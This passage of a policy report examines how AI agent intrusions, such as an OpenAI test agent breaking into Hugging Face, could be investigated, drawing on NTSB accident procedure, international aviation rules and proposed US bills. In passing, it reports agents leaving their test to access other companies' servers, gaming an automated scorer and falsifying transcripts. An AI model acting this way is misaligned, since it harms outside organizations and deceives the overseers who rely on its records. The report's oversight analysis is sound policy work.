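Organizations should be able to receive rapid notice as well as give it. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organization have a way for outsiders to report incidents, such as when someone believes that one of the organization's systems is attacking their own. The parts supplier would need to make this kind of report to the insurer. AI developers and large operators should publish a contact for such reports, with staff on duty at all hours who can match a network address and a time to an agent's run.

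It is also worth keeping an incident response firm on retainer. The contract should require the firm to supply a model that will process attack logs, which Hugging Face had to find for itself, and to disclose any work it does for AI developers. CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI in July 2026, so Hugging Face would have had good reason to choose a different firm. NIST recommends exercises that include outside parties, and a developer could use one to test whether its evaluation contractor can produce its network logs within a few hours.

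### What doesn't carry over

Incident response guidance assumes an adversary outside the responders' control. Responders may have to choose between removing an intruder immediately and watching it to learn more, which gives it time to do further damage. With an AI agent, the operator can usually stop the run and still keep a record of what the agent did and wrote. Once a harmed organization knows who the operator is, it gains little by letting the agent continue. Its best option is to cut off the agent's access, save its own evidence and call the operator.

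Responders to a human intrusion also have to infer the motive from outside. The State Department saw that the intruders had opened the mailboxes of people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, and concluded that the trip was probably the target. Hugging Face reasoned the same way about the stolen test solutions and was only partly right. An AI developer has the agent's written reasoning and can rerun the model, so outsiders shouldn't have to rely on this kind of inference.

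An AI developer therefore combines the roles that Microsoft and the intruders held separately in 2023. Like Microsoft, it is an identifiable company with records, staff and a reputation to protect, and a contract, court or regulator can require it to cooperate. It also has the kind of evidence that only the intruders had in the email case. That evidence makes access to the developer more valuable than access to Microsoft was, but it also gives the developer more to hide.

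Cleanup also differs. After an ordinary breach, the victim can delete the malware, replace the passwords and fix the vulnerability. The parts supplier can do all of that and still face the same behaviour from another customer's agent the next day, because only the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it everywhere. The supplier's incident isn't over until the developer has reported what it changed and how it tested the change.

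Greene advises against starting a review during an incident, because reviewers' questions distract the people trying to stop it. He also recalls that during Salt Typhoon, companies feared that CISA would pass what they told its responders to the board. Both concerns apply to AI, but waiting is riskier with AI because transcripts may be deleted. Responders could copy the evidence for the reviewers at the start and keep their own conversations with the companies confidential. Reviewers could then start reading the copies while the response continues, and interview the engineers once the urgent work is done.

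## What do transport accident boards do that could carry over?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident board, starts work while an emergency is still under way. To protect the evidence, its investigator joins the officials running the rescue but doesn't take over. The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot make or enforce safety rules. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine a system whose regulators might be part of an investigation.

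### How the NTSB runs an investigation

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) and NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describe the procedure, which leaves little to the goodwill of the companies involved. For an aircraft accident, the main steps are these:

1. The operator notifies the NTSB and files a written report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to give one. The NTSB decides how large an investigation the accident needs.
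2. The operator preserves the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody. Before then, people may move wreckage only to free the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage. If possible, they record its original position in photographs, sketches and notes.
3. The investigator in charge controls who sees the evidence, and the NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests it. Investigators can enter property, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce.
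4. Working groups gather the facts. An NTSB investigator leads each group, which covers one specialty, and the companies and unions involved supply its members.
5. Each group's leader writes a factual report. The companies in the group check its accuracy, and the NTSB puts it in a public file.
6. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the companies. The board's members then settle the probable cause, in major cases at a public meeting.
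7. The NTSB recommends changes and tracks whether anyone makes them, but it can't order anyone to do so.

An AI inquiry could adopt the wreckage rule almost unchanged, with copies of machines and models replacing photographs and sketches. Aircraft operators must also keep their internal memos about an accident until the NTSB allows them to discard them. A similar duty would cover a document like OpenAI's unpublished review of how its staff handle incidents.

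A witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. This rule would help engineers who fear for their jobs.

The fines are too small to carry over. In 2021 the maximum civil penalty was $1,742, though each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Prison is a stronger deterrent. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft can face up to 10 years. An equivalent law for AI would have to explicitly cover transcripts and model weights.

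Because the NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, the changes it asks for can take years. In 2018 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, to require cockpit recorders that hold 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA issued its final rule for newly built aircraft, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), more than seven years later. In 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to have procedures for saving recordings after an accident. The FAA (2026) responded in July by recommending that operators check their manuals.

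A board that writes no rules can criticize the agency that does. In 2021, more than 70 experts discussed an NTSB for cybersecurity at a workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center, and participants thought regulators might find it difficult to criticize themselves. An AI board that also licensed models would have a reason to overlook its own licensing mistakes.

### Lawsuits and crimes

No part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court struck out both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Litigants can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, because federal regulations in the eCFR define the barred report as the one containing the probable cause and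 other determinations.

This is almost the opposite of legal privilege, because the NTSB publishes its analysis but courts can't use it as evidence. In the invented case, a board could publish its view that the insurer's vague instructions caused the agent to overwrite the parts supplier's prices. The supplier could sue using the transcript and its own logs, but it would have to prove the cause again, which is hard for a small company that can't afford an expert. The bar is probably still justified, because without it the insurer's engineers would have much more to fear from answering frankly.

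The protection is weaker against prosecutors. As written, it covers only civil suits for damages. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority* (2017), NTSB investigations normally have priority over those of other federal agencies. But if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the FBI takes priority, though the NTSB may continue its own inquiry.

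This rule fits an agent's intrusion badly. Until July 20, Hugging Face had good reason to think a criminal had attacked it, so the FBI would have had priority. Once OpenAI came forward, the same events looked like a test gone wrong. The law sets out how priority passes to the FBI but not how it returns to the safety board. An AI version should return priority to the board if no person intended the harm. The agent's apparent intention is a poor test, because almost any break-in by an agent will look deliberate.

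Prosecution can also discourage witnesses from speaking. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the criminalization of aviation accidents, one speaker called information from aviation employees one of the NTSB's most important tools and warned against criminalizing human error. An engineer who let a run continue after an alert would worry about prosecution, just as a mechanic who forgot a bolt would.

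### Why manufacturers take part

The NTSB calls the organizations that assist it "parties." NTSB's *The Party System* explains that only the FAA has a right to take part. The NTSB chooses the others from organizations that can supply technical experts and whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident. An airline accident usually brings in the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions.

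Party representatives take instructions from the NTSB. They can't hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers, and where practical they must not have been directly involved in the accident. A company that reviews its own conduct must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings, marking anything privileged. After at least 10 days' notice, the NTSB can publish a company's trade secrets if a key finding depends on them. METR had no such power at OpenAI, which had the final say over non-public information.

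In 1999 the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to examine the board's methods because of potential conflicts of interest. Salon (1999) reported that critics thought the NTSB didn't push companies hard enough for information that might implicate them. Defenders replied that everyone involved had a conflict, and that the conflicts balanced one another.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) found that the party process worked well under most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. It recommended strengthening the process rather than abandoning it. The concern persisted, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

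The practical argument for including manufacturers in an investigation is that they know their machines best, and a small agency can't keep specialists in every aircraft. This applies even more to large AI models. A university laboratory could rerun a model, but it wouldn't know which training change had preceded a new behaviour or which log had stopped recording, so the developer's engineers have to take part.

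The defence about balance is weaker because it works only if the parties have opposing interests and enough expertise to challenge one another. In METR's inquiry at OpenAI, OpenAI was the only company supplying evidence and explanations. If Hugging Face and Modal had been parties, they could have challenged OpenAI's account before publication. A victim with no technical staff to offer could not become a party, so it would need another way to submit evidence.

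### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the cabin wall of a nearly new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 at about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The crew landed safely in Portland, Oregon, and eight people had minor injuries.

The investigators lost one of their best records, the cockpit audio of the emergency. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours. Nobody pulled its circuit breaker after landing, so new sound overwrote the emergency, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The NTSB later concluded that Alaska Airlines' procedures for saving recordings were ineffective.

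Physical evidence filled part of the gap. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that four bolts meant to hold the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Nobody ever found the bolts, but the NTSB's public meeting summary, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), reports that the holes lacked the damage bolts would have left if they had been in place when the plug moved. Boeing workers had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and someone then closed it without the bolts.

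Boeing could not produce a record of that work. Its rules required a form whenever workers removed an installed part, but nobody filled one in, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. Security footage might have helped, but UPI (2024) reported that Boeing told the NTSB it kept footage for only 30 days. The work took place in September 2023, so the footage was almost certainly gone well before the accident.

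In March 2024 Homendy complained to senators that Boeing had not supplied everything her team had asked for. Boeing replied that it had since provided the names of employees who might have done the work, and that if the removal was undocumented, there would be no documents to share (Fortune, 2024). This was logically sound, but it amounted to admitting that the recording system had failed.

The NTSB took 17 months to determine the probable cause. Investigators still didn't know who had reinstalled the plug, according to Michigan Public (2025), but they found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, that its rules for removing parts had caused problems for at least 10 years, and that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix them. An AI investigator could treat OpenAI's June 27 alert the same way and focus on why the company's procedures allowed the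 run to continue, because that matters more for prevention than which engineer approved it.

The NTSB could not assess Boeing's safety culture or say whether workers had been under harmful pressure. It had interviewed only a small group of employees about the aircraft, and their views were mixed. A long work stoppage at Boeing then prevented a wider survey. The NTSB instead recommended that an independent panel review the company's safety culture.

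The NTSB also sanctioned Boeing during this case for breaking the party agreement it had signed. On June 25, 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information about the investigation and discussed possible causes, both of which the agreement prohibited. Two days later, NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party but lose access to the information the investigation produced. The NTSB would also subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing and bar it from questioning other participants there.

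The NTSB explained the severity of its sanctions in a letter to Boeing (NTSB, 2024). It had already warned Boeing once that year, and it found that some of what the executive said was inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. It considered removing Boeing from the investigation altogether. Boeing apologized and acknowledged that its comments had "overstepped" the NTSB's role, according to FLYING's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door Plug Blow Out Investigative Details*.

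The sanction took away something Boeing valued, but Boeing still had to supply evidence. METR had nothing comparable to withhold from OpenAI. But copying the whole publicity rule would be a mistake. Under that rule, parties may use what they learn to fix safety problems internally, but they need the investigator's approval to release almost any of it outside their organizations. Hugging Face would have needed permission to publish its July 27 reconstruction, and other companies might have waited longer for network addresses and file names to search for.

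An AI version should let parties publish facts that help others find or stop an intrusion, and restrict only their explanations of the cause. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have announced its three incidents on July 30, but it would have had to omit its mistaken claim about why the models had acted.

### Software under investigation in Tempe

The NTSB has investigated software as well as mechanical parts. For example, it investigated a March 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB can select road crashes to investigate in cooperation with a state, but it doesn't investigate every road death.

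The car's data let investigators reconstruct what its software had detected. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the sensors picked up Herzberg nearly six seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

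The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. It also criticized Arizona's oversight of testing. Prosecutors saw no basis for charging Uber and charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The safety investigation could therefore address company decisions that the criminal case could not.

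Uber reran the recorded sensor data through revised software and reported that the new version would have begun braking about four seconds before the impact. This resembles rerunning an agent's transcript and has a similar weakness, since success on one old recording doesn't show how the software will handle a different street. The Tempe crash was also easier to explain than the Hugging Face intrusion because it involved one car and a few seconds of data.

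### When an accident crosses borders

When an aviation accident involves several countries, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, makes the country where it happened responsible for the investigation. Other countries take part through an accredited representative. The NTSB fills that role when the aircraft has a US operator or was registered, designed or made in the United States. It can bring in technical advisers, who work under its direction.

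If a Boeing aircraft crashed in Kenya, Kenya would lead the investigation. The NTSB would send a representative, and Boeing's engineers could advise the NTSB. Kenya would get the engineers' expertise without Boeing running the investigation.

Suppose that in the invented case the parts supplier is German, the insurer is British and the model's developer is American. The roles would carry over roughly as follows:

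| Role in aviation | Closest AI equivalent | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the accident happened | Home of the harmed organization | Germany leads |
| Country of the operator | Home of the organization running the agent | Britain sends a representative |
| Country of design | Home of the developer | The United States sends a representative, with the developer's engineers as advisers |
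| Country of manufacture | No close equivalent, though the host of the computers might qualify | The cloud provider's country helps to obtain logs |

The table uses the harmed organization's home country because investigators can usually establish it on the first day. The damaged server could be in a country with no other connection to the case, and the supplier might not know which country that is.

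Annex 13 would give the harmed side the lead in the investigation, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not. An aircraft's wreckage is usually in the country in charge, but in an AI case the transcript, weights and training records would mostly be abroad, so Germany would depend on Britain and the United States to obtain them. The accredited representatives would have to provide evidence as well as advice, and they could do that only if their own countries' laws let them demand it.

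An agent can also harm organizations in many places at once. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, and investigators running 15 separate inquiries would all have asked Anthropic for the same transcript. Annex 13 lets the country where an accident happened delegate the investigation to another country by agreement, and AI investigations would probably need that option more often than aviation investigations do.

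### Does the comparison hold?

Most of the published objections concern cyberattacks rather than AI agents, and some are weaker when the attacker is a developer's own model.

Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible" (R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*). A developer that released a model every six weeks would release about 12 in the 17 months the door-plug case took. By then, people might no longer be using the model under investigation.

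A board need not save everything for its final report. The NTSB can issue recommendations while an investigation is still running, and METR published within four weeks of signing its agreement, though its scope was narrower. Some causes also outlast any one model. Boeing's trouble with its parts-removal rules lasted at least a decade, and a company that doesn't pass alerts between teams can have the same problem with its next model. An AI board should publish the facts and urgent advice within weeks, then take longer to examine training and management.

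An AI board could keep its caseload manageable by investigating only some incidents. *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity?* (Beyer, Birnbaum and Zech, 2018) contrasted the NTSB's roughly 2,000 aviation and 500 other investigations a year with Microsoft's report of up to a million cyberattacks a day. (The NTSB's process guide gives lower figures, about 1,200 and 60.) But most attacks fail or resemble earlier ones, and Beyer and colleagues expected a board to investigate only some. The NTSB already chooses which road accidents to investigate, and it can take on other transport accidents that are catastrophic or keep recurring. An AI board could use a similar threshold, such as any case in which an agent entered another organization's systems without permission. The known cases of 2026 would not have overwhelmed it, though nobody knows how many more went unnoticed.

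Secrecy is harder to deal with. At a 2021 Black Hat session covered by SC Magazine, the law scholar Scott Shackelford pointed out that "it's a lot harder to hide an airline disaster than a cyberattack". The January incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for at least six months. A board can't investigate incidents that nobody reports, so it would depend on developers searching their own transcripts and on a duty to disclose what they find.

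A board would also help when the facts of an incident are secret. At the Belfer workshop, one participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five security breaches. Another, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of them, said the paper was wrong and that the facts of that case weren't public. Engineers may have been drawing lessons from a mistaken account, and an investigator with subpoena power and a right to publish could have corrected it.

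Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, said at the same Black Hat session that almost all the accidents the NTSB investigates are inadvertent, and that people cooperate because nobody wants a plane to crash. Cyberattacks are deliberate, he said, so investigators also have to find a culprit. The NTSB depends on openness, whereas criminal cases usually need secrecy, and Hart knew of no precedent for an agency that conducts both safety and criminal investigations.

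Hart's objection is weaker when a developer's own agent causes the harm. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted the intrusion, and nobody had to catch OpenAI's agents once OpenAI had identified them. The companies still had to worry about their reputations and possible lawsuits, but so did Boeing. If someone deliberately directs an agent to attack, Hart's distinction applies fully and the police should lead.

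The Belfer report replies that an intelligent adversary complicates an investigation but doesn't make it pointless. Adversaries delete evidence and may change tactics once they read the findings. AI agents also tamper with evidence, and METR has found transcripts they falsified. Published reports could end up in the training data of later models, so a board should leave out evasion methods that work.

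Another difficulty on the Belfer list is easier to resolve with AI. After a human attack, investigators have to guess whether a missing defence would have stopped the intruder or just sent them another way. With an AI agent, they can add the defence and rerun the model, as long as signs of a test don't change how the model behaves.

The lack of common standards is the most serious gap. Aviation is heavily regulated, whereas the Belfer report described information technology as largely unregulated. The law requires airliners to carry recorders, and the FAA sets how long the recordings must last. No comparable rule specified what OpenAI's agents had to record, and the transcripts METR received did not include times for individual actions.

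Shackelford credited part of the NTSB's success to a worldwide network of similar boards, and thought that cybersecurity could build on existing international standards. A board could also press for better records, as the NTSB has done with cockpit recorders. But the FAA's delay on longer recordings lasted seven years, and AI developers should not wait for a board to exist before they decide what an agent's recorder captures and how long to keep the data. Even with subpoena power and 17 months, the door-plug investigators could not recover two hours of cockpit sound, and one form had never been filled in.

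## Who should lead, and with what legal powers?

An accident board can demand any record that still exists, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for everything it read. Several public authorities can already force an AI developer to hand over evidence, and some began doing so in the second half of 2026, but none of them has the job of finding out why an agent attacked another company.

### What authorities can demand now

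Police and prosecutors have the strongest legal powers. In the United States, they can search premises with a judge's warrant, and a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious charges, can order people to testify and produce documents. These powers are less useful once an operator admits that its own test went wrong. Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to someone who specifically intended to access a computer without authorization. In many of the year's cases, no human had asked for or suggested the agent's break-in. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would give the FBI a reason to keep investigating, but it would also discourage the engineers who worked on the test from talking to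 investigators.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving a crime. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. But because the FTC investigates business practices, it could find that a developer had exaggerated its safeguards without ever learning why an AI agent acted as it did.

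State attorneys general moved faster. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the Hugging Face intrusion, including its agents' use of other companies' accounts, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). After that letter, OpenAI would have struggled to blame any later loss of records on carelessness. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The order relies on the state's deceptive trade practices law and defines OpenAI to include its employees, board members and affiliates, so in principle it covers whatever the on-call staff wrote on June 27. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expects Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states and calls the attorneys general "de facto AI regulators". They can get documents,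 but most of them probably lack staff who can interpret a million-token transcript or design a rerun.

Congress can also demand evidence and publish what it learns. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senator Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. Such a letter isn't binding, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and on December 2 they promised investigations starting in January. These inquiries depend on which party controls the chamber. They also compete with one another, and LaCasse notes that members of committees that already oversee AI might not support a new one.

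The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The office can also demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. But this reporting duty, which is separate from the one in Article 73, applies to models that a company has put on the European market, so it may not cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

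### A duty to report is not a power to investigate

A reporting law makes a company give its own account of an incident. Investigators need a separate power to get the company's records and check that account against them, and most of the new US laws require reports without granting that power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack involved none of these, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and it requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion is hard to apply here because,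 as the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED explained, the models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". The agents were also mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the attack to California.

New York's RAISE Act will set a stricter deadline. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LaCasse reports that one new California law requires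 the state to designate organizations to assess the risks of new models, and another sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. An annual auditor might notice that a company keeps poor logs, but reconstructing an attack would not be its job. The register could be a good place to find people who can do that.

Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't have changed much in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced the link the next day, well within even a 72-hour limit.

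A deadline would have mattered more in Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and that Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it wrote to a general government inbox. The delay after discovery was between 10 and 40 days. A 72-hour limit would have removed most of it, but only if the law had required OpenAI to tell the victim as well as a US regulator. The limit would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because the clock starts only when the developer learns of the breach.

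### The proposals for an investigating body

In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Alabama and the FTC have shown that agencies can demand evidence, but neither has a mandate to establish technical causes, so the argument still holds. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR.

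Senator Ed Markey's bill comes closest to this. It would create a five-person Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would choose the members, subject to Senate approval, and each would serve for five years. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault or liability.

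Other bills would give existing departments new duties. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing.

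Researchers proposed something similar before the 2026 incidents. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, supported by mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security*, Ortega (2025) modelled an AI scheme on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

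| Proposal | What would trigger it | What the body could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | An agent's attack that affects federal systems or critical infrastructure, or a near miss | Subpoena witnesses and review the incident without assigning fault | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Outside testing: interference with a shutdown, concealment, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Order a shutdown, subpoena records and testimony, inspect sites to check compliance | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
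| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorized access, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Subpoena records and testimony to check compliance | Introduced June 2026 |
| Institute for Law & AI | "Clear triggers", still to be defined | Compel evidence, examine systems, hire experts | Proposed in a newspaper article, September 2026 |
| CSET | A significant incident | Find root causes and recommend changes | Research recommendation |
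| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | Examine the model and order developers to improve their safeguards | Research proposal, 2025 |

### Which incidents would count?

Several of these triggers might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Markey's board would look at attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure. The US government counts information technology as a critical sector, so a broad reading could include Hugging Face, but it would almost certainly exclude a small parts supplier.

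The Kill Switch Act has a bigger gap, which is its exclusion for testing. The bill would cover a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test throughout. The Department of Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. A court might accept either argument. The House draft is dated July 13, the day Hugging Face ended the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI announced its role, so the drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind. Congress should amend the bill so that the exclusion ends as soon as a model affects anyone outside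 the test.

Moran's reporting bill handles testing better. It would exempt behaviour that a developer elicited solely through a test designed to elicit it, provided the model was not in production use and the behaviour didn't indicate how it would act in deployment. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit attacks on specified target software, not on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if the Commerce Department had designated the model as covered. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. This would include a case where the developer's safeguards all failed but a hospital noticed the agent in time.

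Ortega instead proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government. If the developer had claimed that a model couldn't break into company networks by itself, a single break-in would have to be reported, whatever the damage. This avoids arguments about the size of the loss, but it gives developers a reason to write vague claims that no event could weaken. The scheme also covers only models released to the public, although Ortega notes that it could extend to internal use.

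### What could investigators get, and who could see it?

Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had broken the reporting rules, for example by filing a late or incomplete report. It would not give the department a general power to investigate why the incident happened.

The Kill Switch Act offers broader powers, including the power to investigate outside the United States where the law allows, and penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, order the remedy, enforce the order and investigate. Nobody outside the department would be responsible for finding out whether its order had made things worse. Ortega's agency would have a similar problem, because it would investigate incidents after telling developers which safeguards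 to use. Markey's board would avoid this problem by staying out of regulation and enforcement.

The Kill Switch Act would also preserve evidence too late. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, the bill requires companies to keep forensic records. But under its text, a company must preserve a model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation) only after the department has ordered it to act. If a developer discovers an incident 16 days after it happened and takes the full 15 days to report it, any log on a 30-day deletion schedule will be gone by then unless the developer had another reason to save it. The duty to preserve should start automatically when the developer learns of the incident, as it does for aircraft wreckage.

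Another Senate bill might help with preservation, though that isn't its purpose. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. If the agency kept a copy or a hash, investigators could later check that nobody had substituted another version. This wouldn't help with research models that a company never releases.

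Warner's bill would also create an AI Risk Board to design tests and recommend good practice. The board would not investigate incidents, but its membership rules are worth borrowing. It would include experts who work for AI developers and experts who don't, and every member would have to publicly disclose relevant financial and employment ties. Members could not take part in decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers, and anyone who broke the conflict-of-interest policy would lose their seat.

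Incident reporting under Warner's bill would be voluntary. CSET's review of other industries suggests that this would not be enough. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET would keep voluntary reporting only alongside mandatory reporting, and would also let the public report incidents. Public reporting matters to a harmed organization, which may know of an incident before the developer does.

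The two House bills serve harmed organizations worst on confidentiality. Both would exempt developers' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Moran's bill would also require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs. Neither bill would require anyone to notify the organization that was attacked by the agent. Drafters could fix this by requiring the developer to notify the victim when it notifies the government, and to give the victim every part of the report that concerns the victim's systems.

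Moran's bill would also bar litigants and prosecutors from using a report against the developer in court, and bar any government from using the information in it to regulate or penalize the company, except for breaking the reporting law itself. This goes well beyond the protection for NTSB reports, which keeps the board's findings out of lawsuits for damages. The restriction is sensible in that companies will report earlier and more fully if no one can use the report against them. The company would also still be liable for anything that others can prove from independent evidence. But a regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw from a report would have to prove it again from other sources before it could penalize the company. A narrower rule would protect what a company writes in the report and leave regulators free to act on the facts.

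### Objections to new powers

At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before he considered new ones. He also doubted the value of a rule that takes Congress two or three years to write, because the technology would look entirely different by then. That objection is stronger against technical standards than against an investigating body, because the power to demand a transcript, interview an engineer or query a model doesn't depend on how the next model works. In the 2026 cases, existing laws let authorities demand documents but didn't give anyone the job of explaining the cause or telling the victim, which partly answers Burlison's first question.

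Neil Chilson, of the nonprofit Abundance Institute, argued at the same hearing that incidents like the one at Hugging Face "trace back to human decisions". He said people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, so the law could simply require them to take reasonable care. He is right that people made these decisions, but a harmed organization needs evidence of them to prove carelessness, and the developer holds nearly all of that evidence. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover those decisions. Chilson's argument is therefore a good reason to give investigators access to staff and internal messages as well as to the model.

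Arnold and Llerena anticipated the objection that investigators would search broadly for company secrets or that companies would face many inquiries at once. They propose opening an investigation only on a clear trigger, limiting it to the incident, protecting certain confidential information by law, and giving one agency priority over the others. That priority would spare companies much duplicated work. By October, OpenAI had received demands or questions about the incident or its safety practices from the FTC, Alabama and Hawley's subcommittee, as well as the preservation letter from 15 states. If the leading agency is slow or reluctant, though, the others need to be able to continue.

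### Will any of them become law?

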